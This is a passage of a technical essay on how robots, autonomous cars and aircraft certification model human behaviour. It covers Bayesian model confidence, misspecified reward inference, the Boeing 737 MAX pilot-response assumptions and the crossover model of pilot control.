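Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. That name is misleading here, because a person who walks around a puddle of coffee is behaving perfectly sensibly. Fisac and colleagues therefore treated β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the motion it is observing, and called it *model confidence*. Instead of fixing β in advance, their software keeps a probability b(β) for each of several values and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves:

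new b(β) = P(u | x; β) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) · b(β′), with the sum running over all the values β′ under consideration.

One update is easy to work by hand. Suppose a person can choose between two actions of value 0 and −1, and β is either 1 or 5, each with probability one half. The model gives the worse action a probability of e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269 if β = 1, and e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.0067 if β = 5. If the person takes the worse action, the probability that β = 1 becomes

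0.269 × 0.5 / (0.269 × 0.5 + 0.0067 × 0.5) = 0.976,

or about 98%. The predicted chance that the next action will also be the worse one rises from 14% to 26%.

The robot regains confidence in its model much more slowly than it loses it. If the person had taken the better action, the probability of β = 5 would have risen only from 50% to 58%, because both values of β predict good actions most of the time. After one bad action, the person must take about twelve good ones in a row before the two values are equally likely again. This asymmetry favours safety, but a single odd step can make the robot cautious for some time. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality, so that older evidence gradually counts for less. Their software used about ten values of β, few enough for the update to run in real time.

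### From confidence to a collision limit

To predict where the person will be, the software starts from their current position and applies the action probabilities one step at a time. It does this for each value of β and averages the results, weighted by b(β). The prediction is a narrow band leading to the goal when confidence is high, but it spreads out in all directions when confidence is low, so the planner has to keep further away from the person.

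The aircraft's own motion needs a separate guarantee. FaSTrack computes in advance a box around the planned position that the aircraft will not leave, provided that disturbances such as wind stay within a stated limit. The planner adds this box to a 0.3-metre square around the person to get the rectangle of positions where the person could be in a collision. It then adds up the predicted probability that the person will be in that rectangle at a given moment. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner discards that point and every route through it.

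The stated requirement limits the probability of a collision over the whole flight, but this procedure limits only the highest probability at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues made this substitution because the whole-flight probability would have taken too long to compute. That probability is always at least as high as the single-moment maximum. If ten moments each carry a 0.9% risk and the possible collisions are mutually exclusive, the total risk is 9%, yet the plan passes the 1% test. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation can underestimate the risk, but argued that the robot keeps replanning and can correct itself as the danger grows. Replanning helps only if the robot can still get out of the way, and their planner limited the quadcopter to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second. The paper's claim that the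 planned flights are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability" is too strong, because the 1% threshold for rejecting plans does not bound the collision probability of a whole flight, even if the human model is correct.

### The quadcopter experiments

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the robot that estimated β with two that fixed it, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. They also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

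In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, and all three robots kept a safe distance. In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map. The robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In the third, people walked to two listed goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. The three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

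These results show that an adaptive β can work better than a badly chosen fixed one. They are weaker evidence about other fixed values, because the two tested, 10 and 0.05, are opposite extremes. The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated aircraft. Also, 48 walks are far too few to check a 1% limit on collisions.

### What the check cannot do

The robot can lower its confidence in its model of a person only after the person has taken a surprising step. How much evidence it needs depends on the prior, the probabilities the designer sets at the start. If the designer in the worked example had been optimistic and given β = 5 a probability of 99%, one bad action would raise the probability of β = 1 only to 29%, and a second would raise it to 94%.

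The certificate also depends on the family of models, because low confidence makes predictions vaguer without making them correct. Even at β = 0, its lowest value, the model gives the worse of two actions a probability of only 50%. If a person takes that action every time, the prediction stays off by 50 percentage points however long the robot observes them. A planner that respects a 1% limit under the vague prediction will usually leave more room, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it leaves enough.

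In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how long the evidence takes to accumulate. They treated the learning procedure as a dynamical system. Its state is the person's position and the robot's current probabilities, and its input is the person's next action. A computer can then search all possible sequences of human actions for the one that brings the probabilities to a chosen level soonest or latest.

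In a simulated bookshop, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot a model that assumed a person was walking to the door. They asked how soon the robot, starting from even odds, could become 90% sure that the model was no use. If the person moved in the most revealing way possible, this took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. At the model's walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers about 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. A person near the door can reveal the error quickly by walking away. In a cramped corner, every open path is a plausible way to the door, so the person's first few steps reveal little. An optimistic prior lengthened the delay. Bajcsy and colleagues concluded that a robot should be more cautious around people in tight spaces, and that a planner that takes longer than this minimum to revise its plan cannot react in time.

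Planners can also use the longest time a robot could need to learn a person's goal. For example, an autonomous car turning left across the path of an oncoming car may not know whether that car will go straight on or turn. A *contingency plan* guards against both possibilities for a while, then branches into a separate plan for each. If it branches too early, the car may commit itself before it can tell what the other driver is doing. In simulations with a branching time of about a third of a second, chosen by rule of thumb, the cars collided when the prior favoured neither goal or the wrong one. When the plan instead branched at the longest possible learning time, the average gap between the cars was a little over half a metre, whatever the prior. The car also finished nearer its goal than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. However, the gaps varied so much between trials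 that the averages do not rule out individual collisions. The limit on learning time also held only for drivers who had one of the two listed goals and never took an action to which the model gave a probability below 27%.

### Keeping every likely action

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that depends less on exact probabilities. At each step, its predictor uses the human model to discard actions whose probability is below a threshold δ, and treats the rest as equally possible. It then computes every position the person could reach through the remaining actions, updating the robot's probabilities for the person's goal along the way. The robot avoids all of these positions.

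Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a person walking straight ahead at each of five steps. The probability of the person walking straight ahead all five times is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so a planner that ignores outcomes below 1% may discard that path even though each step is ordinary. With δ = 0.2, the set-based predictor keeps the path.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, in which the robot's model assumed a person would walk to one of two goals, but the person walked between them. A predictor that used the full probabilities gave too little weight to the space straight ahead, so the robot collided with the person. The set-based predictor included that space, so the robot went round the person. The researchers repeated the scenario with a real wheeled robot and a human participant.

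The method's own guarantee needs a weaker assumption about people. If the robot currently assigns a probability of at least δ to every action that the real person has at least a δ probability of taking, the predicted set contains every position the person can reach by those actions. The probabilities can otherwise be wrong. Choosing δ is still a matter of judgement. As δ falls to zero, the set grows to include everywhere a person could physically go, and the robot may be unable to move. If δ is too high, the set leaves out places where people really go.

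A robot that starts out too pessimistic about its model of a person has to give that person more room than necessary until it corrects the error. Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long this would take. Their robot started with a 90% probability that a person was moving at random, when in fact the person was walking more or less straight. The robot took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach a 90% probability that the person was walking this way.

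### When drivers respond to the car

A weakness of the methods described so far, and of the simple driver models that Sadigh lists, is that they leave out the person's reactions to the robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adds model confidence to a model in which the human driver and the autonomous car influence each other. The human is either a follower, who responds to the car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to respond. The software estimates the human's role and β together from the last two seconds of driving.

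Tian and colleagues used the model in a *safety monitor*, a program that takes over from the planner when a collision is close. A conventional monitor finds every situation in which the car might be unable to avoid a collision if the other driver did the worst thing physically possible. This is safe, but the monitor constantly interrupts the planner. Their monitor first removes human trajectories to which the model gives a probability below 0.001, then guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in the rest. If the driver stops behaving as modelled, β falls, almost every trajectory becomes likely enough to keep, and the monitor goes back to guarding against the worst case.

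The simulated task was merging at a roundabout, and the main comparisons were averaged over 20 interactions for each kind of driver. One kind followed the game model. Another, meant to represent a distracted person, held the controls constant. The override rate is how often the monitor took over.

| Safety monitor | Simulated driver | Collision rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Follows the model | 0% | 23.3 |
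| Worst case | Distracted | 0% | 42.1 |
| Game model with model confidence | Follows the model | 0% | 4.7 |
| Game model with model confidence | Distracted | 0% | 41.7 |
| Game model without model confidence | Distracted | 25% | 11.3 |
| Model confidence without the game model | Follows the model | 0% | 24.7 |

Without model confidence, the car relied on the game model even when the driver was ignoring the car, and a quarter of the interactions ended in a collision. Adding model confidence eliminated the collisions and made the monitor behave almost exactly like the worst-case one. The last row shows that the check cannot make up for a poor model. When the monitor's model assumed that drivers ignore the car, confidence in its predictions never rose because this driver did respond, so the monitor took over as often as one with no human model.

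No collisions in 20 simulated interactions is encouraging but falls well short of a guarantee. The argument for safety also has a gap, because the monitor needs time to detect a distracted driver and until then guards against only a reduced set of actions. Meanwhile, the car may enter a situation that the worst-case monitor would have avoided, which by definition is one it can no longer be sure of escaping. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some ordinary driving.

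### Corrections the robot cannot represent

Fisac and colleagues assumed that the robot had already been given a suitable description of what people want. Some robots have to learn this from the people they work for, and a wrong assumption then changes what the robot tries to do as well as what it predicts. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a seven-jointed arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The robot represents a person's wishes as weights on a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop. If someone pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, but the features do not include tilt, an ordinary learning method will attribute the push to one of the features it has. The robot may then wrongly learn that the person wants the cup carried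 at a different height.

Bobu and colleagues detected such pushes by their inefficiency. Let u be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimated confidence is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints and λ is the weight the person gives to saving effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1, and suppose that a push of size 2 would have been enough. If the person pushes with a force of 2.1, β is about 8.5, and the push was probably about the known features. If they push with a force of 5, mostly in some other direction, β is about 0.17. The robot compares β with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew, and works out the probability that its features can explain this one. The lower that probability, the less it changes its weights.

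In a study with twelve participants, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β when the corrections concerned something the robot could not represent. The two methods did equally well when the corrections concerned a feature it could represent. The method helps only by keeping the robot from learning the wrong thing, so a robot that ignores a push about tilt still carries the cup at an angle. Participants' ratings of how well the robot understood them did not differ significantly between the two methods.

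The check failed in both directions when another twelve people demonstrated the task by guiding the arm. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their body, a feature the robot could not represent, some also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When they were asked to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot could represent, most lowered it gradually. The mathematically best path goes straight down and then along the table top, so individual demonstrations looked poor. The robot identified the right feature clearly only when it combined all twelve people's demonstrations.

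The mistake about the laptop shows a general problem with such checks. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with more features to choose from will more often find one that fits by accident. A richer model therefore reduces misspecification, but any misspecification that remains is harder to notice and can be detected only with more varied evidence.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from biases

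A robot with low confidence has learned that its list of goals is inadequate, but not what the missing goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no learner, however powerful, can infer both what people want and how imperfectly they pursue it from behaviour alone, even with perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation.

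A person can be modelled by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

A pedestrian who always waits for a safe gap may plan sensibly and want to avoid injury. They may instead want nothing at all and wait out of fixed habit. They may value each action they take for its own sake, and so always get exactly what they want. They may even want to be run over, but plan so badly that they always choose the action that prevents it. All four descriptions predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it cannot show which is correct.

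Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that this does not help. A program for the pedestrian's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to add "and they want nothing" or "and they want whatever they do", while a realistic account of human wants and biases is much longer. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planning adds almost nothing to the length, so the account in which the pedestrian wants to be run over is about as simple as the sensible one. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the sensible account the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as semi-formal and limit it to "reasonable" languages.

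The result is less damaging to a collision guarantee than it sounds, because the planner needs to know only what the pedestrian will do, and all four descriptions give the same prediction. They have different implications for how to help the person and for what the person would do if the situation changed. For example, if the city installed a barrier that made it safe to walk at any time, the sensible pedestrian would stop waiting, but the habitual one would still wait.

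Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method for inferring goals must include assumptions about people that cannot be learned by observing them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The noisy-rational model also makes one, because it requires that β not be negative, which rules out people who systematically choose what they like least.

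### How small errors in the human model affect inferred goals

Suppose a designer accepts an assumption of this kind and gets it nearly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred goals will then be nearly right as well. They measured the error in the human model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) ln(P(u)/Q(u)), with the sum running over the possible actions u,

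where P is the person's true behaviour and Q the model's prediction. It is zero when the two agree. For the operators on a dull shift, who answer in time with probability 0.79 when the model's figure is 0.904, it is about 0.058.

The first theorem of Hong and colleagues applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that, for any set of recordings and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true goals are far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. These are a handful of points among infinitely many, so changing them barely affects the divergence between the person and the model, but they are the only evidence the learner has. Such a person might be very likely to turn the wheel by exactly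 3.1 degrees and very unlikely to turn it by 3.2. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

Their second theorem rules such people out. It assumes that the probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, has a single smooth peak. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. A number c measures how sharply the peak curves. Then, averaged over possible recordings,

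(squared error in θ) ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between person and model).

With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.058, the squared error is at most 0.116, so the error is at most about 0.34. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the bound on the error requires a quarter of the divergence. The assumption covers the real person as well as the model, so a designer cannot verify it by inspecting the software. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. In their experiments with small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using both simulated biases and recordings of real players, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

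However, assuming that people are noisily rational may not be a small error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that assumed noisy rationality, and found that the wrong assumption made inference much worse, including in a driving task. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even with the wrong parameter value. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which is weak when the divergence is large.

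A robot that underestimates how short-sighted a person is can misjudge their goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver can choose between a benefit of 1 now and a benefit of 3 five steps later, and that each step of delay reduces a benefit's value to the driver by 30%. The later benefit is then worth 3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.50, so the driver takes the first. A robot that sees this choice but assumes a reduction of only 5% per step will conclude that the later benefit is worth less than 1/0.95⁵ = 1.29, when its true value is 3. If the robot uses this estimate to help the driver, it will give up later benefits for immediate ones far too readily. A wrong β is less serious, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the person's options in the right order.

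Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to draw this distinction in general. They noted that the standard models of behaviour are misspecified in most applications, and that few researchers had studied the consequences. Earlier work had mostly tried to reduce the error by adding detail to the models or learning them from data. Skalse and Abate instead looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for a given behavioural model to tolerate a given error, which a designer could use to work out how much of the misspecification to remove. They returned to the subject in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

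An accurate estimate of a person's goals does not by itself support a planning guarantee. Robots infer goals so that they can act on them in surroundings where nobody has recorded any behaviour, and in some surroundings a slight error about goals can cause a large difference in outcome. For this reason, Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward parameters rather than in the robot's resulting performance. They could not derive a bound on performance without some prior knowledge of the new surroundings.

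## Changes of situation and task

When operators moved to a duller shift in an earlier example, the model's prediction became wrong although they behaved as before in each state. The same kind of change can break a safety limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator fails to respond to a prompt with probability 0.001 when attentive and 0.05 when distracted. If operators are distracted 5% of the time, the average failure probability is

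0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345,

well inside a limit of 1%. On a duller route, where operators are distracted 30% of the time, it is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0157,

and the system breaks the limit. If q is the share of time that operators are distracted, the average is 0.001 + 0.049q, so the limit holds only while q is below about 18%.

Averaging also makes backup measures look better than they are. Suppose the machine repeats any prompt that gets no answer. A designer who knows only the average of 0.00345 will calculate the probability of two misses as 0.00345², or about 0.000012. But distraction often outlasts a prompt. If the operator stays in the same condition for both prompts, the probability is 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.05², or about 0.000126, roughly ten times as high. An operator who has just missed a prompt has a 72% probability of being distracted, so most repeated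 prompts go to distracted operators, who miss 5% of them.

In this example the operator's distraction is unrelated to the machine, but in a cockpit one fault can both require a response and make that response harder.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. Both had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose further up when the aircraft was at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface, to bring the nose down, using readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle,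 MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The assessment contained a human model written in words. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault that all 737 pilots train for, and follow the memorised procedure. The crew disconnects the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, then trims the aircraft by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they agreed with the guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration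 (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds, as FAA guidance presumes for a runaway stabiliser, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times, and added that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

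Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how much protection a system needs, and at this level Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a cause for the movement, because they wanted to assess the response to the movement itself. They therefore left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor in a 737 cockpit. Such a sensor can set off the *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it makes the captain's airspeed and altitude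 disagree with the first officer's, which triggers two more alerts.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. In November 2012, one of its engineers described simulator trials in which one pilot, helped by teamwork, stopped a runaway in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA. The trials covered only one manoeuvre, a tightening turn, and can't show how many pilots would be that slow, but they did show that four seconds was a typical time and not an upper limit.

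The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, so the NTSB could compare three crews.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between left and right sensors | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a master caution light |
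| Response to MCAS | Nose-up trim, then cutout switches | Nose-up trim | Nose-up trim, then cutout switches |
| What followed | Captain restored power, the problem returned, and he cut it again | More than 20 further activations in six minutes | Crew apparently restored power, and MCAS activated again |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed because the cockpit displays disagreed. The crew repeatedly countered MCAS with nose-up trim, but did not fully counter the last few activations. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first trimmed about twelve seconds after a nine-second stabiliser movement began, or three seconds after it ended. The crew later used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About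 half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS activated five seconds after these inputs.

All three crews received the input that Boeing had modelled, and all retrimmed, as Boeing had assumed. But neither crew on the fatal flights carried out the runaway procedure when the stabiliser first moved. One possible reason is that the movement did not look like a runaway, because it stopped after about ten seconds and paused whenever the pilots trimmed. Another is that most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the FAA had let Boeing remove it from their manuals. The NTSB emphasised a third, the number of simultaneous alerts, which add to pilots' workload and make it harder to see which procedure to follow. Three flights are too few to separate these influences, and the board also listed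 system design, training and previous experience among the factors that affect a crew's response.

In the earlier notation, x is the movement of the stabiliser, u is the crew's response and z is the set of other alerts. Boeing tested P(u | x, z) with no other alerts present. When a faulty sensor triggers MCAS, other alerts are practically certain, so the test covered a case that this fault would almost never produce. In the opening example, distraction changed the weights in an average, whereas here nearly all the weight fell on a case without any data.

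Boeing's model also treated each MCAS activation as a fresh event, leaving out how far the stabiliser had already moved and how tired the pilots' arms were. Boeing engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations in 2016 and judged them no worse than a single one, although one engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

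The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the agency to make Boeing consider how all possible alerts would affect pilots wherever a 737 MAX safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, to require the same of the manufacturers of all other large US-certified airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for regulations requiring their use. The last two recommendations were to set standards for diagnostic tools that show a crew which action is most urgent, and then to have the tools installed. The board's chairman told a Senate committee that Indonesia's final accident report had repeated all seven (Sumwalt, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*).

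### What the FAA has changed

The FAA's first measure, nine days after the Lion Air crash, was to order a change to the flight manual. The change added a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and instructions for pilots to use the runaway procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA (2022) treated the crew's recognition and response as one of several safety issues, along with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and always leaves the pilots able to counter it with the control column. Much less now depends on how fast pilots react, so the redesign does not require a better model of them.

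Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical validation method, and must reflect the consensus of human-factors experts. This condition applies only from the day after the FAA issues certain related regulations. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of guidance last updated in September 2025, has no title on the subject. This is only weak evidence that the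 revision had not been issued by then, because it could be part of a broader document such as the flight test guide.

The law on alerts has had clearer results. Since December 2022, a newly certified airliner has needed an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs whose manufacturers applied for certification before the 2020 act are exempt, including the remaining versions of the MAX, so Congress later added separate requirements for that family. They take effect one and three years after the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10, which it did on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). From October 2027, a new MAX must have FAA-approved safety enhancements before it can receive an airworthiness certificate, and from October 2029 no one may operate a MAX without them. The FAA's notice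 to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, applies these limits to all five versions registered in the United States. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had required updates to the flight-control software and the alerting system, partly in response to the NTSB.

The agency's boards that determine training requirements for a new airliner must now also include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents and made fifteen of its own, on subjects including assumptions about crews and pilot response time. In December 2024, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* published a method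 for predicting crew errors, and a year later it published one for choosing representative test pilots.

These measures make it less likely that a manufacturer will test the wrong pilots or hide an urgent alert among minor ones. They do less to change the kind of model in use. A realistic response time is still a single number, and the Ethiopian crew's difficulties continued after they had found the right switches. In a 2024 report to the FAA, the agency's human-factors advisers described an urgent need for experiments to establish how alerting systems should direct a crew's attention, and expected the research to take several years.

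### Pilots who adapt to the aircraft

The MAX crews faced familiar controls in unfamiliar circumstances. Behaviour can also change with the task, and one of the most successful models of human control works because it allows for this. Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed this *crossover model* in the 1960s for pilots who continuously correct a visible error, such as the angle between the aircraft's nose and a target.

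Control engineers describe each part of such a loop by a *transfer function*, a formula in a variable s that relates output to input. Dividing by s means adding up the input over time, and multiplying by e^(−τs) means delaying it by τ seconds. If Yₚ describes the pilot and Y꜀ the aircraft, the model is

Yₚ · Y꜀ = ω e^(−τs) / s.

The aircraft's nose thus moves towards the target at a rate equal to ω times the error τ seconds ago. With ω = 4 per second and τ = 0.25 seconds, an error of one degree a quarter of a second ago makes the nose turn at four degrees per second now. The constant ω is the *crossover frequency*. The pilot corrects errors that change more slowly than this but mostly fails to correct faster ones. MathWorks, a software company that supplies a ready-made version of the model, warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and that the pilot's dynamics change with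 the aircraft's.

Dividing both sides by Y꜀ gives the behaviour the model predicts for each kind of aircraft. In the table, K is the sensitivity of the stick.

| Effect of holding the stick to one side | Aircraft, Y꜀ | Pilot, Yₚ | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed angle | K | (ω/K) e^(−τs) / s | Builds up the correction gradually |
| A steady rotation | K/s | (ω/K) e^(−τs) | Moves the stick in proportion to the error |
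| An ever faster rotation | K/s² | (ω/K) s e^(−τs) | Responds to how fast the error is changing |

The same pilot therefore follows three different rules in three aircraft. Only the product of pilot and aircraft keeps its form, and even then ω and τ vary somewhat with the task. Because Yₚ changes with the aircraft, a designer who fits it in one and uses it unchanged for another will have the wrong model of the pilot.

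A model that keeps the pilot's gain fixed can wrongly predict a loss of control. The loop is stable only if ωτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57, because corrections that are both strong and late arrive after the error has reversed. In the second aircraft in the table, with K = 1, a pilot with ω = 4 and τ = 0.25 has a gain (stick movement per unit of error) of 4. The loop is stable because ωτ is 1. If a software update doubles the sensitivity to K = 2, a model with the old gain gives ω = 8 and ωτ = 2, and so predicts oscillations that grow until the pilot loses control. A real pilot soon moves the stick half as far, and ω returns to about 4. In the third aircraft, no gain makes the loop stable if the pilot moves the stick only in proportion to the error, yet people learn to fly such aircraft.

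The crossover model describes a pilot who has already adapted to the aircraft, so it cannot be used to predict how long adapting takes. If a fault doubles the control sensitivity in mid-flight, the pilot will at first fly with the old gain, and the aircraft can oscillate until the pilot adjusts.

Researchers have built adaptive pilot models to fill this gap. In *An Ad-Hoc Adaptive Pilot Model for Pitch Axis Gross Acquisition Tasks*, Hanson tuned the crossover model to data from human pilots in a simulated fighter aircraft under a series of changes in its dynamics. A gain and a time delay were enough to describe the pilot in most cases. This supports using few parameters, provided the designer re-estimates them for each aircraft. *A model for pilot control behavior in analyzing potential loss-of-control events* describes a pilot model that adapts while a simulated transport aircraft changes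 configuration, and checks its behaviour after adapting against the crossover model. The adaptive model performed better in simulation than a version that did not adapt. This does not show that human pilots adapt as quickly as the model, and the speed of adaptation matters most in the seconds after a fault.

The crossover model has worked well for steady tracking tasks, in cars as well as aircraft. Its success is the best support for Johannsen and Rouse's argument that a good description of the task predicts much of what an operator will do. However, the model doesn't apply to decisions or to sudden inputs such as a step. It could describe how a pilot keeps the nose level with small column movements, but not how the pilot works out that the cutout switches are needed.

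### How long drivers take to respond

Simple models of drivers often treat the reaction time τ as a constant. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of people who had to take back control from an automated car. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

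Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. A fixed safety margin added to the average will therefore cover fewer of the slow drivers in those conditions. Tests can also underestimate takeover times, because participants who have just practised several takeovers respond faster than a driver who has not had to take over in months.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at motorway speed and asked them at intervals to resume control, without time pressure. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds.

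Some of the longest times probably come from drivers who saw no reason to hurry and might have reacted much sooner in an emergency. A short time does not always mean the driver is ready, since someone who seizes the wheel in one second may not yet understand the situation. Sadigh's controller, which asks for help one reaction time τ ahead, would need a different τ for each kind of request and a test of what the driver does next.

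Reaction times also depend on how a conflict develops. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings from ordinary traffic of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. The timing of braking followed *looming*, the rate at which the image of the vehicle in front grows on the driver's retina. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner still when it was growing fast. Engineers have often assumed instead that a driver brakes 1.5 seconds or more after an unexpected hazard begins, for example when the brake lights of the vehicle in front come on.

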